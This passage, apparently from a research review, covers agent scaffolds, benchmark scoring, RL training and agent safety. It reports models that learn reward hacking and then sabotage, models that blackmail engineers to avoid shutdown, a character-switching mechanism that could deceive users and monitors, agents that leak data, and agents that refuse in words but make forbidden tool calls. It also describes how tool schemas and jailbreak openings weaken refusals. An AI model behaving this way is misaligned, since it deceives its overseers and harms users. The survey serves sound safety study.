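OpenAI had found in July that these features mattered for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol had a record of its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

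OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because it trains and deploys its models with them. ARC Prize told The Decoder, a technology news site, that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It treats the Standard figure as the like-for-like one because every model gets the same minimal interface. ARC Prize now reports both this figure and the Provider Adapter figure, which measures how well a model does with the features its own developer built for it.

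OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

Some early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own reporting did so. That comparison changes both the model and the harness. Changing only the model, with the Standard harness in place, raises the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, and changing the harness as well raises it to 99.9%. The new model made a very large difference by itself, although, as in the invented booking figures, the two gains aren't fixed shares of the credit for the model and the harness.

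Both figures measure Astra with a scaffold, and the Standard harness also tests an extra skill, deciding what to write down for later. That is reasonable to test, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage under these conditions. But the 17.5% Astra scored at low reasoning is a badly misleading guide to what it can do in a product that retains its reasoning.

### Twenty-nine attempts at each puzzle

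In February 2026 a scaffold had briefly held the lead on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. The tasks in ARC-AGI-2 are static. The solver receives a few pairs of grids, each showing a pattern before and after a transformation. It must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and it may submit two answers.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that made up to 29 separate attempts at each puzzle. GPT-5.2 produced 21 of them, Gemini 3 seven and Claude Opus 4.5 one. In some attempts the model worked from a text version of the grids, in some it worked from a slightly distorted picture, and in others it wrote a program to carry out the transformation. If the early attempts agreed strongly, the system stopped there to save money. Three further calls to GPT-5.2 then acted as judges. Each judge received all the attempts with their reasoning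 and chose two answers, and the software combined their choices.

This system scored 72.9% on the semi-private puzzles at $38.99 per task. GPT-5.2 on its own, at a very high reasoning setting, scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task. Adding the scaffold and the two other models therefore raised the score by 20 points and made each task about 20 times as expensive.

The lead lasted only days. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports a score of 84.6%, which ARC Prize verified, for an updated version of that reasoning mode. Land had expected something like this and had written that the gap between such a system and its best single model would probably narrow as models improved.

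This result doesn't clearly show that a bare model beat a scaffold, because Deep Think is a service and users can't inspect everything that happens between their request and its reply. The ARC-AGI-3 paper makes the same point about commercial models in general, which may use their own tools without users seeing it. A leaderboard can separate the systems that outsiders built from the ones that developers sell, but this doesn't fully separate scaffolds from models.

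### Ten models in seven harnesses

The ARC results cover only a few pairings of model and scaffold. Running every model in every scaffold gives a more general measure of how much scaffolds matter. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models and seven scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex. It used 274 office and software tasks, such as cleaning sales data or collecting application documents. A program checked the finished files and gave partial credit.

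Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, give a way to divide up the variation in such a table. Without their separate term for repeated runs, the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ is

$$\bar{y}_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the whole table, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average lies above or below $\mu$, and $\beta_h$ is the same for the harness. The remainder, $\gamma_{mh}$, is how much higher or lower a particular model and harness score together than their separate averages would predict.

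For example, the Harness-Bench average is 65.0. Qwen3.8-27B is 12.2 points below that average and the harness Goose is 2.5 points below it, so adding these differences to the average predicts a score of about 50.3 for the pair. They actually scored 25.9, which makes $\gamma$ about −24.4. GPT-5.6 Terra got its best score with Goose, so the harness isn't bad for every model. Yao and colleagues traced some of Qwen's trouble to its choice of tools and its failure to resume work after fixing a problem.

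Squaring each term and adding up the squares over all 70 pairings gives that term's share of the variation. These shares are calculated from the scores that Yao and colleagues published.

| Models included | Model | Harness | Combination and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen and Gemma | 31% | 28% | 41% |

The last column includes chance because each pairing attempted each task only once. Wang and colleagues could separate out chance because they ran five models in five harnesses three times each on 107 medical tasks. The harness and its combination with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

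The shares change so much between rows because they depend on which models are in the table. Qwen and Gemma have the lowest averages. The other eight models average between 65.8 and 70.7, so choosing one of them over another makes little difference to the average score. Someone choosing among the strongest models therefore has good reason to care about the harness, even though the model matters most across the full range.

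This probably explains some of the disagreement between other studies. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares eight models and four harnesses across many benchmarks, and finds that the gap between the best and worst model is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses public entries to the SWE-bench leaderboard and estimates a range of 37.6 points for scaffolds and 47.9 for models. But the SWE-bench teams chose their own pairings of model and scaffold and put different amounts of work into them, so that estimate is weaker evidence of how much scaffolds affect scores.

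The best combination of model and harness can also change with the task. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 66 configurations on three benchmarks. The ranking of models reversed between some harnesses, and for four of the five models they ran in several harnesses, the best harness depended on the benchmark. These results don't fit well with a general claim that the model or the harness is "what matters".

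### Releasing an ability or adding one

If a model fails in a plain set-up but succeeds in a better one, the scaffold may have let the model use an ability it already had, or the combined system may have an ability that the model lacks. The shares in the table can't show which explanation is right, because a scaffold could raise scores in either way.

The difference is clearest in terms of repeated attempts. Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt in the plain set-up succeeds. The probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

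$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 5%, at least one of 29 attempts succeeds 77% of the time. A scaffold that could identify the right answer would make the system look far more capable, although the model could already produce that answer. If $p$ is zero, extra attempts don't help, and any success must depend on something else in the scaffold.

Land's results mostly support release. On the public puzzles, at least one attempt was correct for 144 of 167 test grids. The judges' final answers were right for 128, and for 127 of those the correct answer was already among the attempts. In one case, 12 attempts agreed on one wrong grid and eight agreed on another, but the judges picked the single correct attempt. Compared with taking the most common answers, the judges gained seven grids in this way.

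In the remaining success, none of the 29 attempts was correct, but a judge combined parts of several wrong ones into the right answer. The judge was GPT-5.2, so the model may be able to do this whenever it has other attempts to read. The attempts also came from three models, and Land reports that Opus alone solved several puzzles from text. The full system may therefore have solved puzzles that no single model in it could, even with many attempts.

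*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports similar evidence from longer tasks. It tested three models on AI research and development work in three harness settings. Changing the harness moved no model's best score across three attempts by more than 0.035, but it moved the average score by as much as 0.055, for Kimi-K2.7-Code. So the harness seems to have affected a model's reliability more than the quality of its best work. However, all three settings used fully developed coding harnesses, and a very basic one might have prevented some successes altogether.

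In some early results on ARC-AGI-3, the harness seems to have added skill to the model's own. Researchers built harnesses around three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without such a harness and 97.1% with one. In another game, it scored 0% both ways. ARC Prize concluded that the model could read the grids and make the moves, given the right handcrafted strategy. People had supplied that strategy, so some of the skill behind the 97.1% was theirs, and the strategy didn't carry over to a game that needed a different one.

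Tools can also contribute to a result. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and for a maze game it wrote programs to find routes and predict how patrols would move. A computer ran these programs without the slips a model might make when working through a long search in text. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which seems right.

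The Provider Adapter is closer to release. Nobody put a strategy into it, and it preserves Astra's own reasoning. Its features are also not enough to win the games, because Sol had retained reasoning and compaction too and reached only 38.3% on the public set, which is easier. This is not conclusive, because a long game might require more accumulated knowledge than Astra ever manages to put in its notes. Astra could not win such a game at all with the Standard harness.

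Researchers could settle the question by giving Astra many fresh attempts with the Standard harness at each game it finishes only with the adapter, using the same total amount of computing. If Astra finished each game at least once, the adapter would have made an existing ability reliable. Luck would be an unlikely explanation, since ARC Prize aimed for levels that random moves win at most once in 10,000 tries, apart from some easy opening levels. If Astra never finished some games, the adapter would be supplying something that Astra needs and can't replace with its own notes. A hundred failures at a game would make a success rate above about 3% unlikely, though they wouldn't prove that the rate is zero.

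The choice of a plain set-up as the experiment's baseline is partly a matter of convention. Even the Standard harness runs a loop, which gives the model an ability to play that it lacks in a single call. The baseline also changes over time. The ARC-AGI-3 paper notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique that outside researchers used with GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into o1. A gain that a tester could once have credited to a scaffold then became part of the model's own score.

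## Models that are themselves trained to act

Tool use, like step-by-step reasoning, was first elicited by prompts and is now also trained into the weights. In 2023 AutoGPT and the Smallville characters ran on models that OpenAI had post-trained mainly for conversation, and the software had to supply instructions at each call for what an agent should do next. Developers now also train models in a loop with tools, letting them attempt long tasks, such as repairing software, and adjusting their parameters according to the result. This training tests the model-first side's claim that post-training adds no new abilities. It also weakens the hope that an agent's goals will all be in text that people can read.

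### One training step

To train the model inside the booking agent, a developer might build a mock railway website and have the model attempt the same booking eight times. The attempts differ because the software samples tokens at random. A program scores each attempt 1 if it ended with the cheapest ticket for a train that arrives by noon, and 0 otherwise. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, automatic checks like this one replace a reward model built from human preferences. They became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

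The last stage is the update. A common method, GRPO, compares the attempts with one another. If attempt $i$ has score $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens the model produced in the successes and lowers it for those in the failures. A limit keeps each update small. With a limit of 20%, training stops raising the probability of a token that started at 0.30 once it reaches 0.36. The update usually excludes the search results, because the website produced them.

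Gato was trained by supervised learning on records of other agents, whereas this model learns from its own attempts. A commenter on a post by Gwern argued that learning from its own attempts makes a model more goal-directed. A model that learns to predict a fixed set of records has to cover every possibility in them, but one that repeatedly learns from its own best outputs can become better and less varied.

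The score applies to the whole attempt, so if the model read the traveller's private emails while making a successful booking, the update makes reading them more likely too. Over many attempts, a useless habit should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so the updates should roughly cancel. But if reading the emails helps the model find the right train, training will reinforce it, whether or not the developer would approve.

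When all eight attempts fail, they all get the same score, so the update has nothing to reinforce. This is why it matters whether the original model can ever do the task.

### Testing whether training adds abilities

Gwern claimed that training on small samples only shifts a model's priors over behaviours it has already learned. Researchers test such claims with pass@k, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ if each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$. A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@100 of 99.4%, so training that makes it succeed every time may only have made an existing ability reliable. If the base model's pass@k stays at zero as $k$ grows and the trained model solves the problem, training has added a new ability.

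A benchmark score averages the chance of solving each problem at least once in the allowed attempts, so the model that scores higher with one attempt can score lower with a hundred. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The first model's score rises from 5% with one attempt to 99.4% with a hundred, while the second's stays at 50%.

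Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual puzzles. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved at one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
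| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score at one attempt, while the range of problems it could solve shrank slightly. On a set of 30 competition problems, a different trained version solved 19, all among the 23 that the base model could solve given enough tries. In a batch of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved all but one of those.

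A model given many attempts at a mathematics problem can reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes, and found at least one valid solution for most of those problems. Their standard may have been generous, since one base-model solution that they print as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then writes 805 where it should have 905. The coding results are better evidence, since a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

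The evidence that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that training fails to widen it. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six training methods that Yue and colleagues compared scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts, but the differences were about a percentage point or less and could easily be chance. None of the six clearly extended what the model could solve, whereas training a model on a stronger model's written solutions did.

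#### Replies and later results

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the training follows a curriculum, usually from easier tasks to harder ones. The booking model could first learn to search, then to compare fares, and then try booking a whole journey with two changes. By then it might sometimes succeed at a task it had always failed before.

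Other replies report that much longer training does extend a model's range, or that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by combining old ones. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), which cites both kinds of result, says training contributes "a few decisions the base model would not make". A few decisions can greatly change how often a model succeeds. If a solution depends on one choice that the base model gets right once in a thousand tries, and training raises that to one in two, the success rate rises 500-fold even though no other step changes.

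*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examines where in a solution the narrowing happens, and its title suggests that this is mainly at the start. If so, a scaffold could recover some of the lost variety by supplying different opening steps.

Yue and colleagues studied single answers, and suggest that training on many rounds of interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. "The base model could already do it" is also a less useful description of long tasks, because the chance of success falls with each step. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right with probability 0.8 completes the task about 1% of the time, so 256 attempts would very probably include a success. With 100 steps, it would succeed about once in five billion attempts. Training that raised each step to 0.99 would bring the success rate on the 100-step task to 37%. For anyone who uses the agent or has to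 guard against it, that ability is new, even if training only shifted the odds of actions the model already took.

So the second step of the model-first argument holds up fairly well for short training on problems with a single answer, but poorly as a general rule. Some of what training adds is mundane. For example, a base model can't have learned a tool-call format that a company invented after collecting the training data, and an agent can't act at all without the right format.

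### A trained character, or the network beneath it

If a model's tendency to act is in its weights, the 2023 question of where an agent's agency comes from becomes a question about what training puts in those weights. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) answers this by building on the simulator view. In this account, a model learns to produce many characters, or personas, during pre-training, when it is trained to predict text. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example counts as evidence about what the Assistant is like, so characters that would have given the reinforced reply become more probable. On this view, one can predict an AI assistant's behavior by asking how the Assistant character would act.

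This is close to Gwern's picture of shifting priors, but it allows for learning. The forum copy of *the persona selection model*, which has a fuller list of its claims, gives Anthropic's tool-call syntax as an example of something no character knows before post-training. The model then learns both the syntax and that the Assistant knows how to use it.

The main evidence is that training can change a model's behavior more broadly than the training content seems to justify. After researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code, it sometimes expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain this by noting that someone who slips flaws into other people's software is more likely to be malicious. This wider effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code, a technique called inoculation prompting.

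A commenter on the forum copy objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Careless programmers write most insecure code, so a model trained on it might have become careless rather than malicious. The reply was that the examples were too blatant for that. By one estimate, about a sixth of them gave every user of a computer full access to a file for no reason. The objection still has some force, because predictions made in advance support a theory more strongly. The inoculation result seems to be better evidence, since the model learned to write nearly the same code in both cases and only the apparent motive changed.

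#### Whether the character is the whole story

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character is the only source of agency in a trained model. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system and the Assistant is like a program running on it, so any goals belong to the Assistant. At the other extreme, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant only as long as doing so serves those aims. People often draw this version as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask.

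They also describe a "router", a simple mechanism that training might add for choosing between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system would deceive its users even though neither character lied, so a monitor that looked for signs of lying might find nothing.

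A different human-like character could also be playing the Assistant and distorting the role for its own ends. Or the model might be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt, without the Assistant intending to.

The experiments count against both extremes, though not decisively. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual conversation format, it continued with the technical data of a programming notebook, much as a base model would. A network with strong aims of its own would presumably show some sign of them there. In another test, a user's message said that a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water, then broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads", which meant the harmless task, 88% of the time and with "tails"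 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. The trained preference had affected the user's text, which would be unexpected if the network only simulated separate characters.

Agent training could produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from a human-like character. Reinforcement learning can teach a network with random initial weights to play Go at a superhuman level without any human games to copy. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of post-training would give such behaviour more opportunity to develop. They had not found their theory any less useful during 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year. A commenter expected agent training to distort the Assistant rather than replace it, for example by changing what the model treats as "honest" so that honesty gets in the way of tasks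 less often. A user who chatted with such a model might not notice the change.

### What agent training does to safety

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a difference of this kind between chat and agentic tasks in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means earning the score without doing the task, for instance by making a test program exit early so it reports a pass. They gave a pretrained model information about such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, to reason about harmful goals and to attempt sabotage when it worked as a coding agent.

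The researchers then gave the model standard safety training with chat-like prompts. It behaved well in tests that resembled chat, but the misaligned behaviour persisted in agentic tasks, even though the weights were the same in both settings. A developer who tested only the chat behaviour would have approved a model that was still dangerous as an agent.

Because the researchers had supplied the tricks, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces this result. But *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that misbehaviour in agentic settings also appeared in a commercial model family, Claude 4, when Anthropic assessed the models during training. In a case study Anthropic released in 2025, models from across the industry faced fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

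In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, preventing the cheating removed the problem, as did more varied safety training. Inoculation prompting also worked. When the training prompts presented the tricks as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. The persona selection model explains this easily, because using a trick the developer has permitted is not evidence of bad character.

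#### Training on harmless tasks

Training on harmless agent tasks can make a model less safe. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained several models on ordinary examples of web browsing and code writing, then gave them harmful tasks. After training, the agents completed more of these tasks and refused fewer. On RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of harmful coding tasks, the paper reports that harmful completions rose by 28% and refusals fell by 17%.

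Greater competence could explain part of the rise in completions, since an agent that is better at operating websites is also better at misusing them, but it doesn't explain the fall in refusals. The researchers compared the probabilities of the first tokens in each reply and found that training had made words that begin a task much more likely, even when the task was harmful. Models tend to continue as they have started, which is why some jailbreaks work by making the reply open with an agreement to help. Perhaps the model learned from thousands of examples that an agent starts work whenever somebody gives it a task. Whether tools weaken refusals without further training is a separate question.

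*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) studies harm that nobody requested. It tested Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, in a scenario where an agent can leak information to pursue a goal that its instructions only imply. The original model leaked in 4.6% of runs. After training on benign examples of tool use, it leaked in 15.5%. After training on examples from an adversarial source, it leaked in about 24%, whether or not the examples had been filtered to make them benign. Developers who check training data one action at a time could therefore miss whatever causes the increase.

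The models in both studies were trained to imitate examples, so the results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts. A single scenario about leaking is also a narrow test. Still, the studies show that developers can't infer from safe training tasks that an agent is safe.

### Is agency safer in the scaffold?

In 2023, one proposal for making language agents safer was to get as much of their agency as possible from the scaffold rather than the weights. Like Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument, it relied on people being able to read and edit goals and plans in text. A model selected for its success at tasks may instead have goals that nobody wrote or can easily find. The proposal allows developers to train a model to be honest or to give good answers to small questions, but not to train it for overall success at complex tasks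 in the world.

The results on agent training support the worry that harmful behavior can come from a model's training rather than from its written instructions. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, the sabotage came from training, and rewriting the agent's instructions would not have removed the tendency to sabotage. Llama 3.3's leaking rate tripled, although nobody had written a goal of leaking anything.

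An objection at the time was that the division between scaffolding and fine-tuning is too crude. A developer might train a model to suggest steps in mathematical proofs and have the program Lean check each proof. Even if the network were completely opaque, a wrong proof would fail the check, so it hardly matters that the skill came from training. This seems right, and it suggests that a better question is whether something reliable checks the model's output before it has an effect. For the booking agent, code can check a price against a limit, but no comparable program can tell whether an agent was right to email a particular file to a particular person.

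Scaffolds can become opaque as well. If a developer automatically tries thousands of them and keeps whichever scores best, the messages between their parts may drift from ordinary English. The proposal's defenders suggested searching only among scaffolds that people can read, even if those perform somewhat worse. They also conceded that combining the two sources could be worse than it looks, because a model with trained goals might misrepresent its reasoning in the text that was supposed to make the agent transparent.

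That combination is now the normal case, so the 2023 proposal is now an argument about how much to rely on each source. A direct test would compare two agents that have the same tools and permissions and are equally good at harmless tasks, one built from a chat model with an elaborate scaffold and the other from an agent-trained model with a simple scaffold. If the agent-trained model did more harm, competence could not be the reason. The studies on harmless training data don't settle this, because their trained agents were also more capable than the originals.

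## The same request in chat and with tools

Several studies from 2026 gave models the same harmful request, or closely matched ones, in chat and as agents with tools. Models often refused in chat but not as agents, even though adding tools doesn't change a model's weights. How often this happened depended heavily on the model and the scaffold.

### Requests that models refused in chat

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Half of the prompts were harmful, such as attempts to see private records without permission, and half were benign. Each request came in three versions: chat without tools, tools, and tools with extra pressure, such as a claim of special authority. Each model received 384 matched sets of harmful requests.

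The minimal scaffold gave the model five tools for the subject area, such as one that changes a student's grade, but no memory or planning. Simple programs checked each tool call against a list of forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or leaving out a required approval. The researchers recorded the calls but did not carry them out.

Their main measure is conditioned divergence. Let $R$ be the set of harmful requests that a model refused in chat, and $U$ the set for which it made an unsafe call when it had tools. Then

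$$\Delta = \frac{|R \cap U|}{|R|}.$$

In chat, Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 requests (75.3%). With tools and no extra pressure, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence is 52%. The calculation excludes requests that the model accepted in chat, so a model can't get a high figure just by refusing very little.

The figure ranged from 10% to 52% across the five models. The last column of this table is derived from Gupta and colleagues' published rates.

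| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call after no chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model was less likely to make an unsafe call for a request it had refused in chat, but the difference was small for Qwen. The chat refusal rate is a poor way to choose between models, because Qwen and Llama both refused about three-quarters of the requests, yet Qwen's divergence was more than twice Llama's. That comparison is itself uncertain, since Llama made unsafe calls on 29% of harmful prompts in these results and on 45% to 61% in the study's later experiments, before any intervention.

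Command-R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. It also tended not to use tools for benign requests, so its low figure partly reflects infrequent tool use in general and is less reassuring than it looks.

The prompts with tools are also worded differently, because they name the tools. In the booking example, the chat version might ask how to find out where a colleague travelled last month, while the other version tells the agent to look it up with a particular search function. If the model refuses only in chat, the reason could be the wording rather than the tool. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they changed both. It would help to know how often the same models refuse one chat wording and accept another.

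### Naming the tool, and refusing after the fact

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested part of this on six models more capable than those in the other study, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had tools in every run, but half of the prompts named the tool to use and half described only the goal. Naming the tool made a significant difference only for GPT-5.2, whose share of runs with a forbidden call was 10 percentage points higher. Naming alone therefore probably doesn't explain most of the divergence, although the smaller models in the other study might be more sensitive to it.

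Standing instructions had much larger effects. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of harmful runs with a neutral prompt, in 73% when the prompt told it to check that each action was authorised, and in 16% when the prompt encouraged it to use tools. Gupta and colleagues also found that safety instructions cut Gemma's divergence from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's was still 39% with them. So a few sentences in the scaffold can make a large difference to safety without making the agent reliable.

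Some agents refuse a request in their text but still call a tool to carry it out. In one of Gupta and colleagues' runs, Gemma wrote that it could not retrieve a patient's record without a proper access request, but in the same reply it called the retrieval tool and asked for protected health information. Even with the safety instructions, Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 runs, about 5% of the harmful runs, in which the model attempted a forbidden call but refused in its final reply.

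Not all of these cases involve a model writing one thing and doing another. The researchers scored only the reply after the tool calls, and in most subject areas they counted any call to a tool holding sensitive data as forbidden. An agent could have looked up the data, found that it was private and then declined to pass it on. Refusing that late may be good enough for a lookup, but it can't undo a payment or a deletion.

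The study also shows how much a safety score can depend on whether an agent uses its tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of harmful runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. But in 74% of its runs, Claude called no tool. In runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

### The refusal direction

*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the wording of the user's request the same and changed only the input around it, adding a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools and descriptions of the tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% in this agent format. The size of the drop may not be typical, because the study reports this comparison for only this model, a small one from 2024.

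To find out what had changed inside the network, both research groups used a method that Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024. At each layer, the network represents the latest token as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers average these lists over many harmful requests and over many benign ones, and take the difference. Scaled to length one, this is the refusal direction:

$$\hat r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert}, \qquad s = h \cdot \hat r.$$

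The score $s$ measures how far a new request lies along that direction. For example, if the lists had only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for benign ones, the direction would be (1, 0), and a request represented by (2.5, 4) would score 2.5. Adding the direction makes some models refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes them refuse less.

Pan and colleagues extracted the direction from chat inputs, then measured how often a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing would give 50%. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B are below, with the parts of the agent format added one at a time.

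| Input | Harmful request scores higher |
|---|---|
| Chat | 92.7% |
| Chat padded to the length of the agent input | 91.6% |
| Chat with a role description | 93.3% |
| Also with instructions for using tools | 89.1% |
| Also with tool descriptions | 74.0% |
| Full agent input, tool descriptions in plain text | 88.5% |
| Full agent input, tool descriptions in nonsense words | 77.6% |

Most of the drop came from adding the tool descriptions, and it seems to depend more on their format than their meaning. Developers usually describe tools in a schema, a set of nested, labelled fields that programs can read. Rewriting the same information as ordinary text reversed most of the drop, while keeping the schema but replacing its words with nonsense reversed little of it. Two other small models showed a similar pattern. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use has taught models to associate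 schemas with taking action. If so, the drop is partly an effect of the kind of training discussed in the previous section.

The table may overstate the loss, because a direction extracted from chat may not fit agent inputs as well. When the researchers extracted a new direction from agent inputs, it ranked the harmful request higher 83.4% of the time, up from 74.0% but still below the result for chat.

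They also tested whether the schema's effect on the network causes harmful actions. They subtracted the schema's average effect from the model's internal numbers as it generated a reply. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. Doubling the amount subtracted made 77.5% of the outputs unusable.

#### Restoring the signal

Gupta and colleagues looked for the same weakening in their five models. When the prompt included tools, the refusal score fell significantly in every model except Llama-3.1-70B. In all five, a low score predicted unsafe calls. A randomly chosen run with an unsafe call had a lower score than a randomly chosen run without one 76% to 86% of the time.

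They then reset the score in each run with tools to its value in the matching chat run. This should have prevented most of the unsafe calls if the weakening were the whole cause, but it prevented only 24% of them in Qwen, 20% in Mistral, 34% in Command-R and 13% in Llama. It prevented 90% in Gemma, which made few unsafe calls to begin with. In most of the runs where the reset prevented an unsafe call, the model made no call at all. When the models still called a tool, 80% to 96% of their calls were unsafe, so restoring the score seems to make a model less likely to act without helping it choose a safer action.

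The evidence is weakest for Qwen, the model with the largest divergence. When Gupta and colleagues removed the direction that carries refusal from Qwen, chat refusals rose from 78% to 94% and unsafe tool calls fell from 46% to 24%, although removing it should make a model refuse less. Restoring the direction also made Qwen safer, apparently because both changes made it call tools less often. So the weakening of this direction can hardly be the main reason that Qwen's chat refusals failed to carry over to tool use. In every model except Command-R, the direction also failed a standard check of its suitability, which measures how much removing it disturbs replies to harmless requests.

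Steering more strongly along the direction is not a practical fix either. In Mistral and Llama, steering strong enough to prevent nearly all unsafe tool calls also removed 87% to 90% of the tool calls for benign requests.

#### Working around the format

Pan and colleagues had more success by changing the scaffold. Their safeguard, SafeKeep, first prompts the agent's model to check whether a request is safe, with the tools described in plain text. If the check passes, the request goes to the ordinary agent with the usual tool schema. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful agent tasks with similar harmless ones, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate for harmful tasks across four models from 23.8% to 70.6%.

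The format accounts for only part of this gain, because the same check with the original schema raised refusals to 45.0%. Plain text also did not help every model. GPT-5.4-mini refused 66.4% of harmful tasks when the check used the schema and 57.4% when it used plain text. The schema may therefore be a particular problem for some models, while a separate safety check seems to help more generally.

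### Complete scaffolds for chemistry

Lee and colleagues put 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, both alone and inside five complete scaffolds that other researchers had built for scientific work. They drew three answers to each request and counted the attack as successful if at least one answer was harmful. When the requests were not disguised, attacks on the models alone had success rates of 2% to 10%. The scaffolds changed these rates by the following amounts, in percentage points.

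| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

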